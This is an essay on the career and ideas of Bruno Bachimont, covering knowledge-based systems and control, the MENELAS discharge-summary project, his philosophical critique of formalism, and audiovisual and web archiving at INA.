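# Bruno Bachimont: a career in medical informatics, audiovisual archives and the philosophy of technology

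## Training, posts and dates

Bruno Bachimont is a French engineer, computer scientist and philosopher who studies what a computer can do with human knowledge and what it has to leave to a human reader. He worked on medical information systems at the Assistance publique–Hôpitaux de Paris (AP-HP), the public hospital group of the Paris region. He then led research at the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), which keeps France's radio and television archives, and later taught and managed research at the Université de technologie de Compiègne (UTC), a state university for engineers. He holds two doctorates, one in computer science and one in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. The second grew out of his job, according to *L'herméneutique matérielle*, Ferri's 2018 review of the thesis. Ferri describes an engineer in medical informatics who had tried to carry out the programme of artificial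 intelligence as he had learned it, and whose daily practice made him doubt its account of what knowledge is. Ferri writes that ten years of work went into the thesis, which would date its beginnings to about 1986, a year after Bachimont left engineering school.

His degrees have firm dates. Several of his posts do not, and the remarks in the table show where a date is an inference.

| Date | Degree or post | Remarks |
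|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Engineering degree, Mines de Nancy | |
| 1990 | Doctorate in computer science, Paris VI | Supervisor: Gérard Sabah |
| Before May 1996 to about 1998 | Medical informatics, AP-HP | Both ends inferred |
| 24 May 1996 | Doctorate in epistemology, École polytechnique | Supervisor: Jean Petitot |
| From 1998 | INA | Titles conflict after 2002 |
| From 2002 | UTC | Overlaps with INA |
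| 2004 | Habilitation, UTC | The qualification for supervising doctoral students |
| From 2006 | Head of research, UTC | Probably the very end of the year |
| 2018 or later | Research directorship, Sorbonne University | Inferred |
| After June 2016 | Move to UTC's Costech laboratory | Inferred |

### The uncertain dates

Bachimont's biographical notes mention AP-HP without saying when he arrived or left. According to Ferri, he was working as a medical informatics engineer when he defended his second thesis in May 1996, and Jean-François Boisvieux, the head of AP-HP's medical informatics department, sat on the jury. He could have started at any point in the preceding decade, even before his first doctorate. His publications give a better indication of when he left. The bibliography *Bruno Bachimont* lists at least 36 papers between 1996 and 2023. The three from 1997 and 1998 deal with the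 language of patient discharge summaries and with electronic medical records, and both papers from 1999 deal with audiovisual documents. This fits a move to INA in 1998 but does not prove it, since papers appear months after the work and he kept publishing about medicine long after he had left the hospitals, including a 2006 paper on intensive care units and a 2012 paper on a core vocabulary for the whole of medicine.

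Sources differ on Bachimont's titles at INA. One biographical note lists him as scientific adviser from 2002 to 2012, but in 2005 he signed as the institute's scientific director. The author note in O'Reilly's *Philosophies of Technologies*, a collective volume, lists him as both research director and scientific adviser there, without dates. He may have run research at INA until UTC recruited him in 2002 and advised the institute from then on, but only if he was still using an old title in 2005. His work at the two institutions overlapped for at least three years, and for ten if the first note is right.

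The 2006 date for his appointment as UTC's head of research also needs care. In *Rapport d'activité et d'orientation 2003-2006*, dated 30 November 2006, Moulier Boutang (2006) thanks Bernard Dubuisson as the university's director of research. Bachimont therefore probably took over in the last weeks of that year, though Dubuisson may have just stepped down when the report was written. It is less clear when Bachimont left. Interactions (2024), the UTC magazine, reported that another person took office in July 2023, but someone else may have served in between.

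Bachimont's title at UTC, *directeur à la recherche*, can mislead foreign readers. It is a management post, whereas a *directeur de recherche* at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, is a senior research scientist, roughly equal in rank to a full professor. Interactions describes the UTC job as representing the university and building relations with the regional government, the CNRS, the other universities of technology and industrial partners; the current holder has cut back on teaching and research to make time for it. The difference is lost in English, and the O'Reilly volume uses "Research Director" both for Bachimont's management post and for the CNRS rank of a fellow author, Pierre Caye.

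The same volume is the source for his research directorship in the Faculty of Science and Engineering at Sorbonne University. He cannot have held the post before January 2018, when two older Paris universities merged to form Sorbonne. The note describes the post as past, and the entry beside it cites a book from 2020, so he held it at some point between 2018 and the early 2020s. By April 2024 his only listed affiliation was as a professor at UTC, in Dumas Primbault and Guhennec's (2024) announcement in *Conférence Publique* of his Lausanne lecture, "Intelligence has always been artificial".

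Twenty years after his doctorate in epistemology, Bachimont still belonged to Heudiasyc, UTC's computer science laboratory. *Bilan / projet unité de recherche* (2016), an October evaluation file from Costech, UTC's laboratory for the human and social sciences, names him as a Heudiasyc member in one proposed project. He does not appear among Costech's 27 permanent researchers of June 2016 or its 20 associates. The O'Reilly note, from 2020 or later, places him at Costech, and he has supervised a thesis there on complexity and AI since October 2024, according to Costech's *Yannis Martin*, the doctoral student's page.

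### Knowledge-based systems and the problem of control

In the 1980s, Bachimont learned symbolic artificial intelligence. People wrote down what an expert knows in a notation that a machine could process, and the machine drew conclusions from it, whereas today's language models learn from masses of examples. A program of this symbolic kind is called a knowledge-based system, or an expert system when it stands in for a specialist. It combines a base of facts about the case in hand, a base of rules about the field, and an inference engine, a general-purpose program that applies the rules to the facts. Knowledge engineering is the discipline of designing such systems, and much of the work is getting experts to put into words what they usually do without explaining it.

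"Control" is the business of deciding which rule to apply next, and why. Four toy rules are enough to show the difficulty.

1. If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis.
2. If you suspect meningitis, order a lumbar puncture.
3. If the patient has a cough, order a chest X-ray.
4. If you suspect meningitis and the optic disc is swollen, order a brain scan.

The patient has a fever, a stiff neck, a cough and a swollen optic disc. The swollen disc is a sign of high pressure inside the skull, which can make a lumbar puncture (drawing fluid from the spine) fatal, so the scan should come first.

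In the teaching slides *Contrôle dans les systèmes experts*, Espinasse (2004) divides the engine's work into a repeating cycle of two phases. In the evaluation phase, the engine finds the rules that could apply and picks one. In the execution phase, it applies that rule and updates the facts. Suppose the engine picks the first applicable rule in the list and never uses a rule twice. At the start, rules 1 and 3 both apply, so it picks rule 1 and adds "suspect meningitis" to the facts. Now rules 2, 3 and 4 all apply. It picks rule 2 and orders the puncture, then the X-ray, and the scan last.

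A different policy is to prefer the rule with the most conditions, on the theory that a more specific rule suits the case better, and to break ties by list order. Rule 1 still goes first. On the second cycle, rule 4 has two conditions and its rivals have one each, so the engine orders the scan before the puncture. The rules, the facts and the final list of orders are the same, but the patient's chances are different because these rules lead to actions on the patient. If the rules only drew conclusions, their sequence would affect only the time taken.

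Both of these runs go from facts to conclusions, which is forward chaining. An engine can also chain backwards from a question. To determine whether to order a puncture, it finds rule 2, which requires a suspicion of meningitis. It then finds rule 1, which can establish that suspicion, checks the fever and the neck, and returns yes. This is efficient because it uses only two of the four rules, but it never checks the rule about the scan.

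The policy of preferring specific rules got the right answer by counting conditions, not by medical reasoning. The program doesn't include the doctor's reason, which is that the puncture is dangerous under high pressure. A designer could add "and a scan has ruled out high pressure" to rule 2, which would be sensible for four rules. With several hundred rules, such conditions accumulate until nobody can tell which describe disease and which only control the order of the program's steps. The other remedy is to write the reason as a separate rule about rules: when one examination can reveal that another is dangerous, it should be done first. Control then becomes a kind of knowledge that people can read and correct.

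To apply that rule about rules, the program must be able to identify a scan and a puncture as examinations, but so far the engine processes these words only as strings of letters. An ontology, in the computing sense, is a structured list of a field's concepts and the relations between them, in a form that a machine can use. It would record that a lumbar puncture is an examination and that meningitis is an infection, so that general rules about examinations or infections could be applied to them. Somebody has to decide what goes into the list and what each term covers, and much of Bachimont's later work in medicine and in the archives concerns that decision.

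### The 1990 doctorate and the book on control

Bachimont wrote his first thesis at Paris VI under Gérard Sabah, a specialist in natural language processing. Hermès published the resulting book, *Le contrôle dans les systèmes à base de connaissances*, in 1992 and reissued it in 1994. The book has two distinct halves, and its subtitle presents it as a contribution to the epistemology of artificial intelligence, which is unusual for what sounds like an engineering topic.

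The first half is a method for studying control, which Bachimont applies to blackboard systems in *Le contrôle dans les systèmes à base de connaissances*. In these systems, specialised modules share a store of partial results, called the blackboard. Each module monitors the store and contributes when it finds something it can use, as specialists might around a real board. This design allows very different kinds of knowledge to be applied to one problem, but it makes control harder because no sequence is set in advance and several modules may be ready to write at once.

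By the end of the 1980s, designers had tried several ways of deciding what a blackboard system should do next. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system from Carnegie Mellon University, used a scheduling procedure in the program code, which was efficient but rigid and closely tied to its application. HASP/SIAP, which interpreted sonar signals, and CRYSALIS, which worked out protein structures, used a hierarchy of control modules, with higher modules directing lower ones. BB1 used a second blackboard for control, so it worked out what to do next in the same way as it worked on the original problem. The designs differ in how much of the reasoning about order they make explicit, and a method for comparing them is clearly useful to an engineer.

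The second half turns from engineering to philosophy. It examines cognitivism, the view that thinking is computation over symbols that represent the world, and sets continental philosophy against it. Cognitivism had a strong case, and some of its best support came from control. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had asked people to think aloud as they solved puzzles, and had written programs that followed many of the same steps in much the same order. If a program reproduces the order of a person's reasoning as well as its result, it looks like a theory of that reasoning. Cognitivism also had practical success. Researchers at Stanford had built MYCIN, a rule-based adviser on serious infections, and in a blind test in 1979 outside specialists rated its treatment of meningitis cases at least as highly as that of the university's own physicians.

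Bachimont opposed cognitivism, the attempt to explain meaning by the processing of symbols alone, with a theory of knowledge and its representation that he named artéfacture. He presents it as a "critical" and "phenomenological" epistemology of artificial intelligence. "Critical" comes from Kant and means an inquiry into the conditions that make knowledge possible. "Phenomenological" comes from Husserl and means a study that starts from how things appear to someone who experiences them. Both approaches take into account the person for whom symbols mean something. In its later form, artéfacture is the building of machines that give people something to think about, rather than machines meant to think.

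The problem of control does not by itself settle the dispute over cognitivism. A critic can point to the toy example, where the engine orders the scan first without understanding why. The cognitivist will answer that the reason was missing and should be added as another rule. The critic replies that something must then choose among the control rules, and so on without end. But the regress does end in the fixed workings of the engine, and a cognitivist can say that human reasoning likewise ends in the fixed workings of a brain, which need no further reason to operate. To get past that point, Bachimont needed an argument about what symbols mean and to whom, which he made at length in his 1996 thesis.

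The book shows that Bachimont had the outline of his critique earlier. Ferri finds the main lines of the later research programme already in the 1992 volume, and artéfacture is central to the second edition, which Bachimont revised and enlarged to 365 pages. This makes it less certain that hospital work led him from engineering to philosophy. That work could have prompted the whole critique if he joined AP-HP in the 1980s. If he joined after 1990, some of it may well have come from his reading, and the hospitals gave him cases to test it on.

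## Medical language at the Paris hospitals and the 1996 thesis on artificial intelligence

Bachimont was already working on medical knowledge in 1993, three years before he defended his second thesis. *Nature, Culture et Artefacture* (Bachimont, 1993) gives his address as Unit 194 of Inserm, the French medical research institute, and cites a forthcoming paper on medical knowledge by a team that included him, Pierre Zweigenbaum, Jacques Bouaud and Jean-François Boisvieux. By early 1995 all four belonged to AP-HP's medical informatics department, along with Jean Charlet, according to *Issues in the Structuring and Acquisition of an Ontology for Medical Language* (Zweigenbaum, Bachimont and colleagues, 1995). In his habilitation memoir, *Arts et sciences du numérique* (2004), Bachimont thanks Charlet as the colleague with whom he sharpened his first concepts.

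The group's large project in those years was MENELAS, a European attempt to make a computer understand patient discharge summaries. Charlet (2017), in *Enjeux de la eSanté*, dates it to 1992–1995. A discharge summary gives the next doctor the essential facts about a hospital stay. Doctors dictated these summaries and secretaries typed them into the computer, so most of a hospital's information about its patients was in ordinary prose that a database could not search. CORDIS, the European Commission's register of research projects, lists seven partners, three languages (French, English and Dutch) and a 36-month plan that ended with trials in hospitals. The partners wanted staff to be able to search for all patients with certain features, so that they could compare cases or test a research hypothesis. They also wanted the program to assign standard medical codes, which people did slowly by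 hand.

All this required representing different wordings of the same fact in the same form. The group made that a principle in *A multi-lingual architecture for building a normalised conceptual representation from medical language* (1995), and added that the form should not depend on the language of the original text.

### From a phrase to a conceptual graph

The texts dealt with coronary disease and often contained the phrase *une angioplastie du segment II*, "an angioplasty of segment II". *Processing Metonymy* (Bouaud, Bachimont and Zweigenbaum, 1996) follows this phrase through the program. An angioplasty widens a narrowed artery. A cardiologist understands the phrase easily, but in the MENELAS ontology "segment II" is a region of space, while an angioplasty acts on a piece of artery, which is a physical object, so the program has to find the connection between the region and the artery.

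The system starts from a grammatical analysis that reduces the phrase to two terms and the relation "of". It looks up each term in a lexicon and replaces it with a concept. For angioplasty it also retrieves a reference model, a network of what the designers recorded about the procedure: it is done to a patient, a physician's reason for it is a stenosis (a narrowing), and it acts on an artery segment. The system uses conceptual graphs, in which labelled relations join concepts. The angioplasty model is its most complex, with 54 concepts and 78 relations.

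The program then searches for a link between the two concepts. It first checks whether one is a kind of the other, in which case it could merge them, but neither is. Next it looks for one concept inside the other's network and doesn't find it, because the angioplasty model contains nothing compatible with segment II. Finally it looks for a concept where the two networks can meet. Both include an artery segment, since the lexicon entry for segment II describes it as the zone of an artery segment. But the networks can also meet in many other ways, and the program finds 6,063 chains that fit what "of" can express.

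The program chooses among these chains using rules of thumb that the designers settled on after some experimenting. It first selects the chains that use the most specific knowledge, then those with the simplest search method, then those whose relations rank highest for "of", then the shortest. If several are still tied, it picks one at random. Here the result is that the angioplasty acts on an artery segment whose zone is segment II. The program repeats this for every grammatical link in a sentence and joins the results into one graph, which other components use to draw inferences and assign codes.

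| Phrase | Link the program chose | Chains considered |
|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty of segment II | Acts on the artery segment whose zone is segment II | 6,063 |
| Angioplasty of a coronary artery | Acts on a segment that is part of the artery | 2,387 |
| Angioplasty of Mr X | Acts on a segment that is part of Mr X | 3,633 |
| Angioplasty of a stenosis | Acts on the segment that the stenosis involves | 2,217 |

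All four phrases use metonymy, naming one thing by means of another closely connected with it. "Of" expresses a different relation in each, and nobody could list all the possible relations in advance. The designers therefore gave it a ranked list of preferred relations instead of a fixed meaning, and the program worked out the rest from the words on either side.

By 1996 the ontology had about 1,800 concept types and 300 relation types. The team tested the whole system on 37 summaries, containing 393 sentences, against answers from health professionals. In the coding task, the program found 48% of the correct codes (recall), and 63% of the codes it gave were correct (precision). It did better on a fixed questionnaire about each patient, with 66% recall and 77% precision. Bouaud and colleagues warn that these figures are somewhat optimistic because the team had used some of the same texts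 to develop the program, but they also describe the program as unfinished.

The scores do not show which step failed, because the team did not evaluate the search for links separately and its statistics for that step cover only 274 sentences. Part of the loss may have happened earlier, in the grammar. The graphs were so detailed that they were hard to check directly, a problem the group addressed in *Evaluating a normalized conceptual representation produced from natural language patient discharge summaries* (1997). Charlet later summed up MENELAS as an ontology and a proof of concept.

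### Who decides what a term means

Zweigenbaum, Bachimont and colleagues held that the most important point in representing knowledge is that what a program does with a representation must conform to its meaning in the field. Doctors, for example, speak of an angioplasty "of the artery" and "of the stenosis" (the narrowing) when they mean the same operation. If a designer concluded from this that a stenosis is a kind of artery, the program would apply every rule about arteries to stenoses. It would then conclude, through formally valid steps, that a patient with two narrowings in one vessel has two diseased arteries, which is medically wrong.

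The MENELAS designers avoided this by keeping the types strictly apart. Nothing in their ontology can be both a segment and an artery, because different conclusions follow from each. They based that decision on the task as well as on medicine, since the representation had to lead to the codes the hospital wanted. A program can check that an ontology is consistent, but it cannot determine from the ontology alone whether "segment" should mean a stretch of space or a stretch of tissue.

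After the project, the group changed its approach. In *From Text to Knowledge* (1998), Zweigenbaum, Bouaud, Bachimont and colleagues conceded that hospitals made very little use of the data such programs extracted from text. They proposed instead an "enriched document" that keeps the summary at the centre and adds the analysis to it, so a clinician who doubts a code can check the sentence it came from.

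### The case for formalism

In his thesis, Bachimont attacks formalism, a view that Ferri divides into two ideas. The first, from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers active between the world wars, is that what a statement conveys lies in the formal relations that structure its content. The second, from the mathematicians David Hilbert and Alan Turing, is that formal logic is a kind of calculation, so a machine can carry it out. If both are right, writing down the relations captures the knowledge, and running the program is reasoning with it.

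The obvious objection is that symbols in a computer mean something only to the person reading them. In the 1993 article, Bachimont explains at length his opponents' good answer to this. Allen Newell proposed that an expression stands for a thing, relative to a process, if what the process does when given the expression depends on that thing. A function given the expression "1 + 2" will behave in a way that depends on 3, so for that function "1 + 2" represents 3, whether or not anyone reads it. On this account, a symbol's meaning is the role it plays inside the program.

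A role inside a program is still not knowledge of the world, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn tried to explain how a program could have such knowledge. We can often understand a complex system only by describing it as an agent with goals and beliefs about things outside it. But only physical patterns can cause behaviour, so Pylyshyn required every difference in meaning that could affect behaviour to have a matching difference in the form of the symbols. A system built this way responds to what its symbols mean while obeying only physical causes. On this view, people work the same way, and a program that treated stenoses and arteries differently wherever a cardiologist would do so would know the difference.

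This account explains how thought could be both meaningful and material, and engineers knew from it what to build. It also fits MENELAS well, since the program distinguishes four uses of "of" by purely formal means.

### The argument of the 1996 thesis

Bachimont's thesis, *Herméneutique matérielle et artéfacture*, has eight chapters and 354 pages and never appeared as a book. Besides Petitot and Boisvieux, the jury included the philosophers Bernard Stiegler, Frédéric Nef and Jean-Michel Salanskis, the artificial intelligence researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and the linguist François Rastier. Bachimont also used the thesis's subtitle, "from machines that think to machines that give food for thought", for *Artéfacture* (Bachimont, 1995), an article for a journal on the anthropology of technology. He had set out the core of the argument in 1993.

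Bachimont accepts the second half of formalism, that formal systems run on machines. Ferri stresses that Bachimont treats this in the thesis as a property of such systems that needs no defence. Bachimont rejects the claim that knowledge consists of formal relations.

The 1993 article starts from two kinds of medical knowledge. The first covers what a doctor can measure, such as a patient's electrolyte balance, and a program that calculates it is valid because its equations rest on physics and chemistry. The second links signs to a diagnosis. Here the doctor interprets what the patient presents in ordinary language, and the symbols a programmer writes are not based on any measured law. Researchers in artificial intelligence want to use this second kind of knowledge, so they have to explain what makes their symbols valid.

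Bachimont draws on Husserl to argue that natural science cannot supply the explanation. A person walking round a house sees one side after another, yet is aware of one house throughout. That single house is the meaning of what the person perceives, and no one view contains it. We can describe how such meanings form and relate to each other. But Bachimont says they do not obey predictive laws like those that govern electrons, and that interpretation is rational but not formal.

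The argument depends on this step, which Bachimont asserts more than he proves. He admits in a footnote that Husserl wrote before anyone had a computational theory of meaning, so Husserl cannot have refuted one. The step may also rule out too much. In the same article, Bachimont speaks well of the "physics of meaning" developed by his supervisor, Petitot, which derives meaning from physical dynamics instead of symbol processing. But he goes on to say that meanings can no more be physical than computational, which would undermine Petitot's programme too.

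Bachimont also charges that cognitivism contradicts itself, because it is meant to show that only matter exists but ends up with two orders of reality, physical matter and symbols, each with its own laws. I doubt that this would worry Newell or Pylyshyn. The same program can run on different hardware without being a second substance, and Bachimont himself describes the functional theory of meaning as a materialism that does not reduce programs to physics.

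His own solution comes from Kant, who faced a similar conflict. Nature works by mechanical causes, yet people also understand it in terms of purposes. Kant let mechanical causes explain nature and kept purposes as a guide to thinking about it. Bachimont treats knowledge in a computer the same way. Saying that MENELAS "knows" where segment II is helps us design it and follow what it does, but the calculation alone explains its behaviour.

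Artéfacture turns this into a working method. The designer first describes what the experts' knowledge means to them, then builds a computation that approximates it. The machine succeeds if it passes a modified Turing test, in which users must be able to recognise in its workings the knowledge they would use to solve the problem themselves, regardless of whether the machine is clever or stupid.

### What follows from the two theses

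Ferri reduces the constructive half of the 1996 thesis to the claims that computing is a natural science whose material object is calculation, and that all knowledge arises through a material inscription and is an interpretation of it. From these claims, Bachimont concludes that calculation is a new medium for recording knowledge, and that people can form new knowledge by interpreting what it produces. He calls the study of how they do so "material hermeneutics".

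The first claim is the more doubtful, because much of computer science consists of theorems that are proved rather than measured, such as the theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. But the conclusion hardly depends on that claim. If knowledge is the interpretation of inscriptions, and computers produce inscriptions that no one has seen before, then computers can give people something to think about. This is a weak result, because a railway timetable or a table of logarithms can do the same. To show that calculation makes new ways of thinking possible, Bachimont needed an account of how one medium differs from another, which he later developed as the theory of the support.

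The other half of the slogan, the move away from machines that think, doesn't follow from the two claims, because both are compatible with a machine that interprets its own inscriptions. Newell could accept the second claim and point out that a program evaluating "1 + 2" interprets its own inscriptions. To rule this out, Bachimont has to add that interpretation is not a formal process, which brings back the premise taken from Husserl. He was more careful in the 1993 article than in his slogan. There he criticises the symbolic programme of Newell and Pylyshyn, and says that artificial intelligence should give up its dream of a thinking machine "without prejudging other approaches".

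### How much the hospital work proves

The dates don't fit very well with Ferri's description of the thesis as a proof by practice. The argument was in print in 1993, when MENELAS was about half finished and had not yet had its final tests. The method of describing meanings by their differences, which the article connects with Husserl, also came from Rastier. Bachimont wrote in January 2004 that he had been meeting Rastier regularly for more than 15 years. That puts their first meetings before his first doctorate, so this part of the critique may owe more to Rastier than to the hospitals.

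Bachimont also grants that formal systems work, but holds that the designers put the meaning in and the doctors read it out. On this view, even 90% recall would not have shown that MENELAS understood medicine, so its actual recall of 48% is not evidence for his position.

A defender of formal modelling would say that MENELAS supports their case. The program handled context, the supposed obstacle, by calculation, at least for the typical phrases of a narrow field. Bouaud and colleagues blamed its errors on missing or overcomplicated models and on a lack of information about how words combine, and the remedy for each is better formal knowledge. Naomi Sager's group at New York University used a formal grammar of medical language to extract information from discharge summaries, with 92.5% recall and 98.6% precision. The tasks were different, so these results don't rank the two systems, but they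 make it hard to treat the MENELAS figures as evidence that formal modelling is limited in principle.

Later work at the same hospitals strengthens this reply. *Improving Phenotyping of Patients With Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases* (2025) applied a mixture of written rules and neural networks, which learn from examples, to AP-HP discharge summaries. On a scale that combines recall and precision, its scores ran from 78.8 for one task to 96.7 for extracting measurements; the MENELAS coding result would be about 54. The test sets were small, and a measurement is easier to find than a diagnosis. Still, written rules alone scored 92.9 at matching drug names to standard codes. *Generalizable and scalable multistage biomedical concept normalization leveraging large language models* (2025) uses large language models to match terms to a standard list of medical concepts. Such a system does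 not need a hand-written reference model of angioplasty, and the 1993 argument, which was aimed at hand-written symbols, does not settle how to judge it.

Bachimont could reply that people still choose the list and judge the matches. They do, but people also teach doctors their categories and mark their examinations, and we don't conclude that doctors know nothing. The dispute therefore depends on whether a machine could itself interpret, which we can't determine from the hospital work.

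It better supports a more modest claim about engineering, that someone has to settle what "segment" or "stenosis" means for the task before the formal work can be right, and that the people who use the results need to be able to return to the text. A formalist could accept both recommendations without giving up formalism. The first became the starting point of ARCHONTE, Bachimont's later method for building ontologies. Charlet raised a similar concern in his later medical work, when Declerck and Charlet (2011) discussed the limits of mechanising thought in *Intelligence artificielle, ontologies et connaissances en médecine*. This is not independent support, since Charlet and Bachimont had worked out their early ideas together.

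## Research at the Institut national de l'audiovisuel

Bachimont went to INA in about 1998. His group's work at the hospitals had started from sentences, but at INA he had to describe pictures and sound, and no lexicon lists the meanings of a camera shot. Recordings are also slow to search, because a 26-minute film takes 26 minutes to watch, and with videotape a viewer could not easily jump to one passage.

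### What INA keeps

INA keeps two collections under different rules. One consists of programmes from the public radio and television channels, which INA has archived since it was founded in 1975 and can sell for reuse, subject to other people's rights in them. The other is the legal deposit, a record of broadcasts modelled on the deposit of printed books that France began in 1537. INA has collected it from public and private channels since 1995. Bachimont explains in *From Archive Broadcasting to Web-based Archive Services* that this legal deposit belongs to the nation, so researchers can consult it but INA cannot sell it.

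In *Audiovisuel et cinéma*, a 2005 issue of the culture ministry's research magazine *Culture et Recherche*, Bachimont put the holdings at 2 million hours, of which INA had digitised more than 200,000. His slides from about the same time list 1.1 million hours of public-channel archives and 930,000 hours of legal deposit, with some overlap. The deposit was growing by 500,000 hours a year, ten times as fast as the archives that INA could sell.

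### Three problems and the projects that addressed them

The 2005 article identifies three problems for INA's research: preserving recordings, describing them and keeping them in use. Preservation is hard because tape decays and the recordings on it are lost. Formats also become obsolete, so an archive needs a working player for each one, long after the manufacturers and the people who understood the machines have gone. Bachimont remarks that this would require a museum of technology beside the archive. Copying everything to new media is more practical, but it has to be repeated as the new formats become obsolete too.

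Many smaller European archives could not afford the research this required. PrestoSpace, a European project that began in February 2004, aimed to give them shared methods. Its 31 partners planned a "Preservation Factory", a standard chain of machines and services. Archives would send their tapes to it, or it would travel to them as a mobile unit.

The Signature program detects reused INA extracts in broadcasts. INA charged for extracts that went on air, but it relied on producers to declare what they had used and could check only samples. Signature calculates a short code from movement and the brightness of parts of the picture, then looks for similar codes in broadcasts. In 2005, a prototype compared about ten channels with nearly 100,000 extracts. It could match a sequence despite an added logo, a tighter frame or altered colours, and staff then checked the results. According to INA's web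 page *Research team*, Signature now sells widely abroad.

PACE automatically built a website from a collection of programmes. For *Le grand échiquier*, a variety show, it located performances, interviews and guests' faces, so a visitor could go from a face to an interview and then to the subjects discussed. PACE's developers hoped that cheap publication would make it worthwhile to put online the many programmes that each interest only a few people. Quaero was a Franco-German programme, planned to last about ten years, to extend search engines to sound and video.

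Bachimont presented all four projects in print, and as scientific director he presumably had some say in INA's part in them. But the evidence that he led three other projects is much stronger. He writes in his habilitation memoir that he personally launched OPALES and CHAPERON, and that a student built PhagoSite under his direction.

| Project | Purpose | Who ran or built it | Bachimont's documented part |
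|---|---|---|---|
| PrestoSpace | Shared preservation methods | INA, with Jean-Hugues Chenot as technical coordinator | Presented it |
| Signature | Tracing reused footage | INA's research department | Presented it |
| PACE | Browsing a collection | INA's research department | Presented it |
| Quaero | Multimedia search | Thomson, a French electronics company | Presented it |
| OPALES | Annotating anthropological films together | INA and partners | Launched it |
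| CHAPERON | Reassembling material for teaching | INA and partners | Launched it |
| PhagoSite | Copying websites for an archive | Thomas Drugeon | Directed the work |

### Describing a news bulletin

The 2005 article divides description into two tasks, in which the archivist first identifies the units of meaning in a recording and how they fit together, then says what each one means. Bachimont's own example of a structure is the news bulletin, which alternates between a presenter in the studio and filmed reports. The opening of an imaginary bulletin from the 1991 Gulf War might look like this:

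| Time | Unit | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | Studio | Presenter introduces a report on oil in the Gulf |
| 0:30–2:30 | Report | Oil pollution caused by the war |
| 1:10–1:16 | Shot inside that report | Seabird covered in oil |
| 2:30–3:00 | Studio | Presenter introduces a report on fuel prices |
| 3:00–4:45 | Report | Drivers at a petrol station |

The habilitation memoir distinguishes three operations, which Bachimont credits to a 2000 work by Gwendal Auffret: locating a passage, qualifying it (saying what it is about) and structuring the results. Here the times locate each unit and the last column qualifies it. The structure places the bird inside the first report and a studio introduction before each report. A user could then ask for the reports without the studio links, or for every shot of a bird in a report about war. The operations depend on each other, since a person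 would mark off six seconds of a report only after deciding that the bird mattered.

The reason a shot matters depends on who is searching for it. Bachimont cites a real case in which television illustrated the Gulf War's pollution with an oiled cormorant filmed after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground in the 1970s. If the bird in the table is that cormorant, a wildlife producer needs to know that the shot shows a cormorant in oil, while a historian of the war needs to know that it shows a different disaster. Someone studying how television connected the war to household costs would ignore the bird and link the two reports. All three descriptions are correct. Bachimont concludes that indexing is an interpretation made for a use, so no index is universal or final, although the recording still limits what an archivist can reasonably say about it.

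### Whether software can extract the content

INA had a very strong practical reason to automate description, because watching or listening to one year's legal deposit just once would have taken more than 300 full-time staff, each working 1,600 hours a year. There is also a good argument that automatic description is possible in principle. An ordinary viewer understands most of a bulletin without seeing the script or the catalogue, so the pictures and sound must be enough for someone with general knowledge, and a program with that knowledge could understand them too.

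Bachimont had already explained his doubts in *La recherche audiovisuelle* (2000), published in Culture et Recherche. He wrote that programs could recognise colours, textures and cuts between shots but remained far from interpreting an image, because most of the necessary information lay in its context. He took an example from MPEG-1, a video compression format that saves space by storing "motion vectors", which point from a block of one frame to a similar block in another. These vectors can't be relied on to follow a moving object, because the encoder chooses them to compress well, and a vector may point to a patch that only looks similar.

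The habilitation memoir turns this into a distinction between descriptors and indexes. A descriptor is information that software extracts from a recording, such as the proportions of colours in a frame. An index is a position in a system of categories that people use to work with a collection. Two frames can have very different colours and both belong under "oil pollution", so a difference in descriptors may not matter to the user. In Bachimont's view, words work better than images as indexes because each word gets its meaning from its contrast with neighbouring words, and images have no such system. He concluded that searching for similar images was possible but not very useful, and that indexing an image with another image was impossible.

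Bachimont applied the same criticism to MPEG-7, a standard format for exchanging descriptions of audiovisual material. He considered the standard rich, and it let users decide how to produce and interpret their descriptions. But its video section mostly covered colour, texture, shape and movement, which programs could already extract. He thought this reflected an assumption that algorithms would eventually extract everything useful. He called that assumption unfounded because nobody could yet derive an interpretation from the physical data.

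However, he grants that similarity would count as indexing if it could sort material into categories, for example by grouping everything sad. So whether software can index is partly a question of fact, and INA's later tools help to answer it.

INA (2022), a presentation from a December 2021 conference, describes a program that identifies the faces of more than 70,000 people. A person's name is a category in the sense Bachimont required, because users who look up different names want different material. A later presentation by Éléonore Alquier, in circulation by January 2025, lists tools that divide broadcasts into programmes and sequences, describe images, transcribe speech, read on-screen text and write summaries. Together, these tools are meant to fill every column of the bulletin table. The list gives no error rates, but it is strong evidence for the extraction side. The distinction between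 descriptors and indexes no longer matches the division of work between software and archivists.

In his 2000 article, Bachimont recommended getting round the limits of image analysis by using knowledge of a programme's context and by analysing the texts that go with it, including transcripts of the speech. This advice has held up better, and INA now uses both methods. Its software extracts names from text and links them to the institute's reference lists, and INA credits the metadata its staff have built up over 46 years. Supporters of extraction can accept this, since speech is part of the signal.

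The evidence also supports his claim that description serves a use. JournalismAI's *Mapping 10 years of French broadcast news* reports that an INA team chose to study personalities, words, places and gender balance before it tested combinations of tools. The team still reviews samples by hand. PACE was similarly limited because someone had to identify the regular features of each new collection and adapt the program to them. FIAT/IFTA's *Changing Sceneries, Changing Roles Part XII* (2026), a volume from the international federation of television archives, calls human validation essential, though archivists have an interest in that conclusion.

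But a description written for a particular use does not need a human author. If a program can describe the bulletin for the historian, it can also do so for the wildlife producer, once someone has specified what each needs. If INA's reference bank included the original cormorant footage, Signature could have matched it to the Gulf report and revealed a reuse that an archivist might easily miss. A person would still have to judge whether the reuse misled viewers.

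### Archiving the web

By 2004, INA was also preparing for a possible legal deposit of the web. Its research covered how to capture sites, organise the copies and let people consult them. Documentalists drew up the list of sites, because Bachimont considered it impossible to choose them automatically, and PhagoSite captured them one at a time.

Consulting archived web pages was a harder problem. A television archive can follow the broadcasting schedule, but the web has no single order, and a page may make little sense without its earlier versions and the pages it links to. Bachimont wanted tools to let readers see these relations and judge whether a page was reliable. He compared this with philology, the scholarly work of establishing a text. Younès Hafri, a doctoral student he helped to supervise, worked on learning people's routes through an archive from a few examples, using Markov chains,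 which estimate the next step from the current one.

INA later took on a legal deposit of the web, and by July 2016 it held 48.5 billion versions of web addresses. In a chapter of *Les nouveaux paradigmes de l'archive*, Boris Blanckemane describes how the institute processes this data.

### Keeping a tradition of reading

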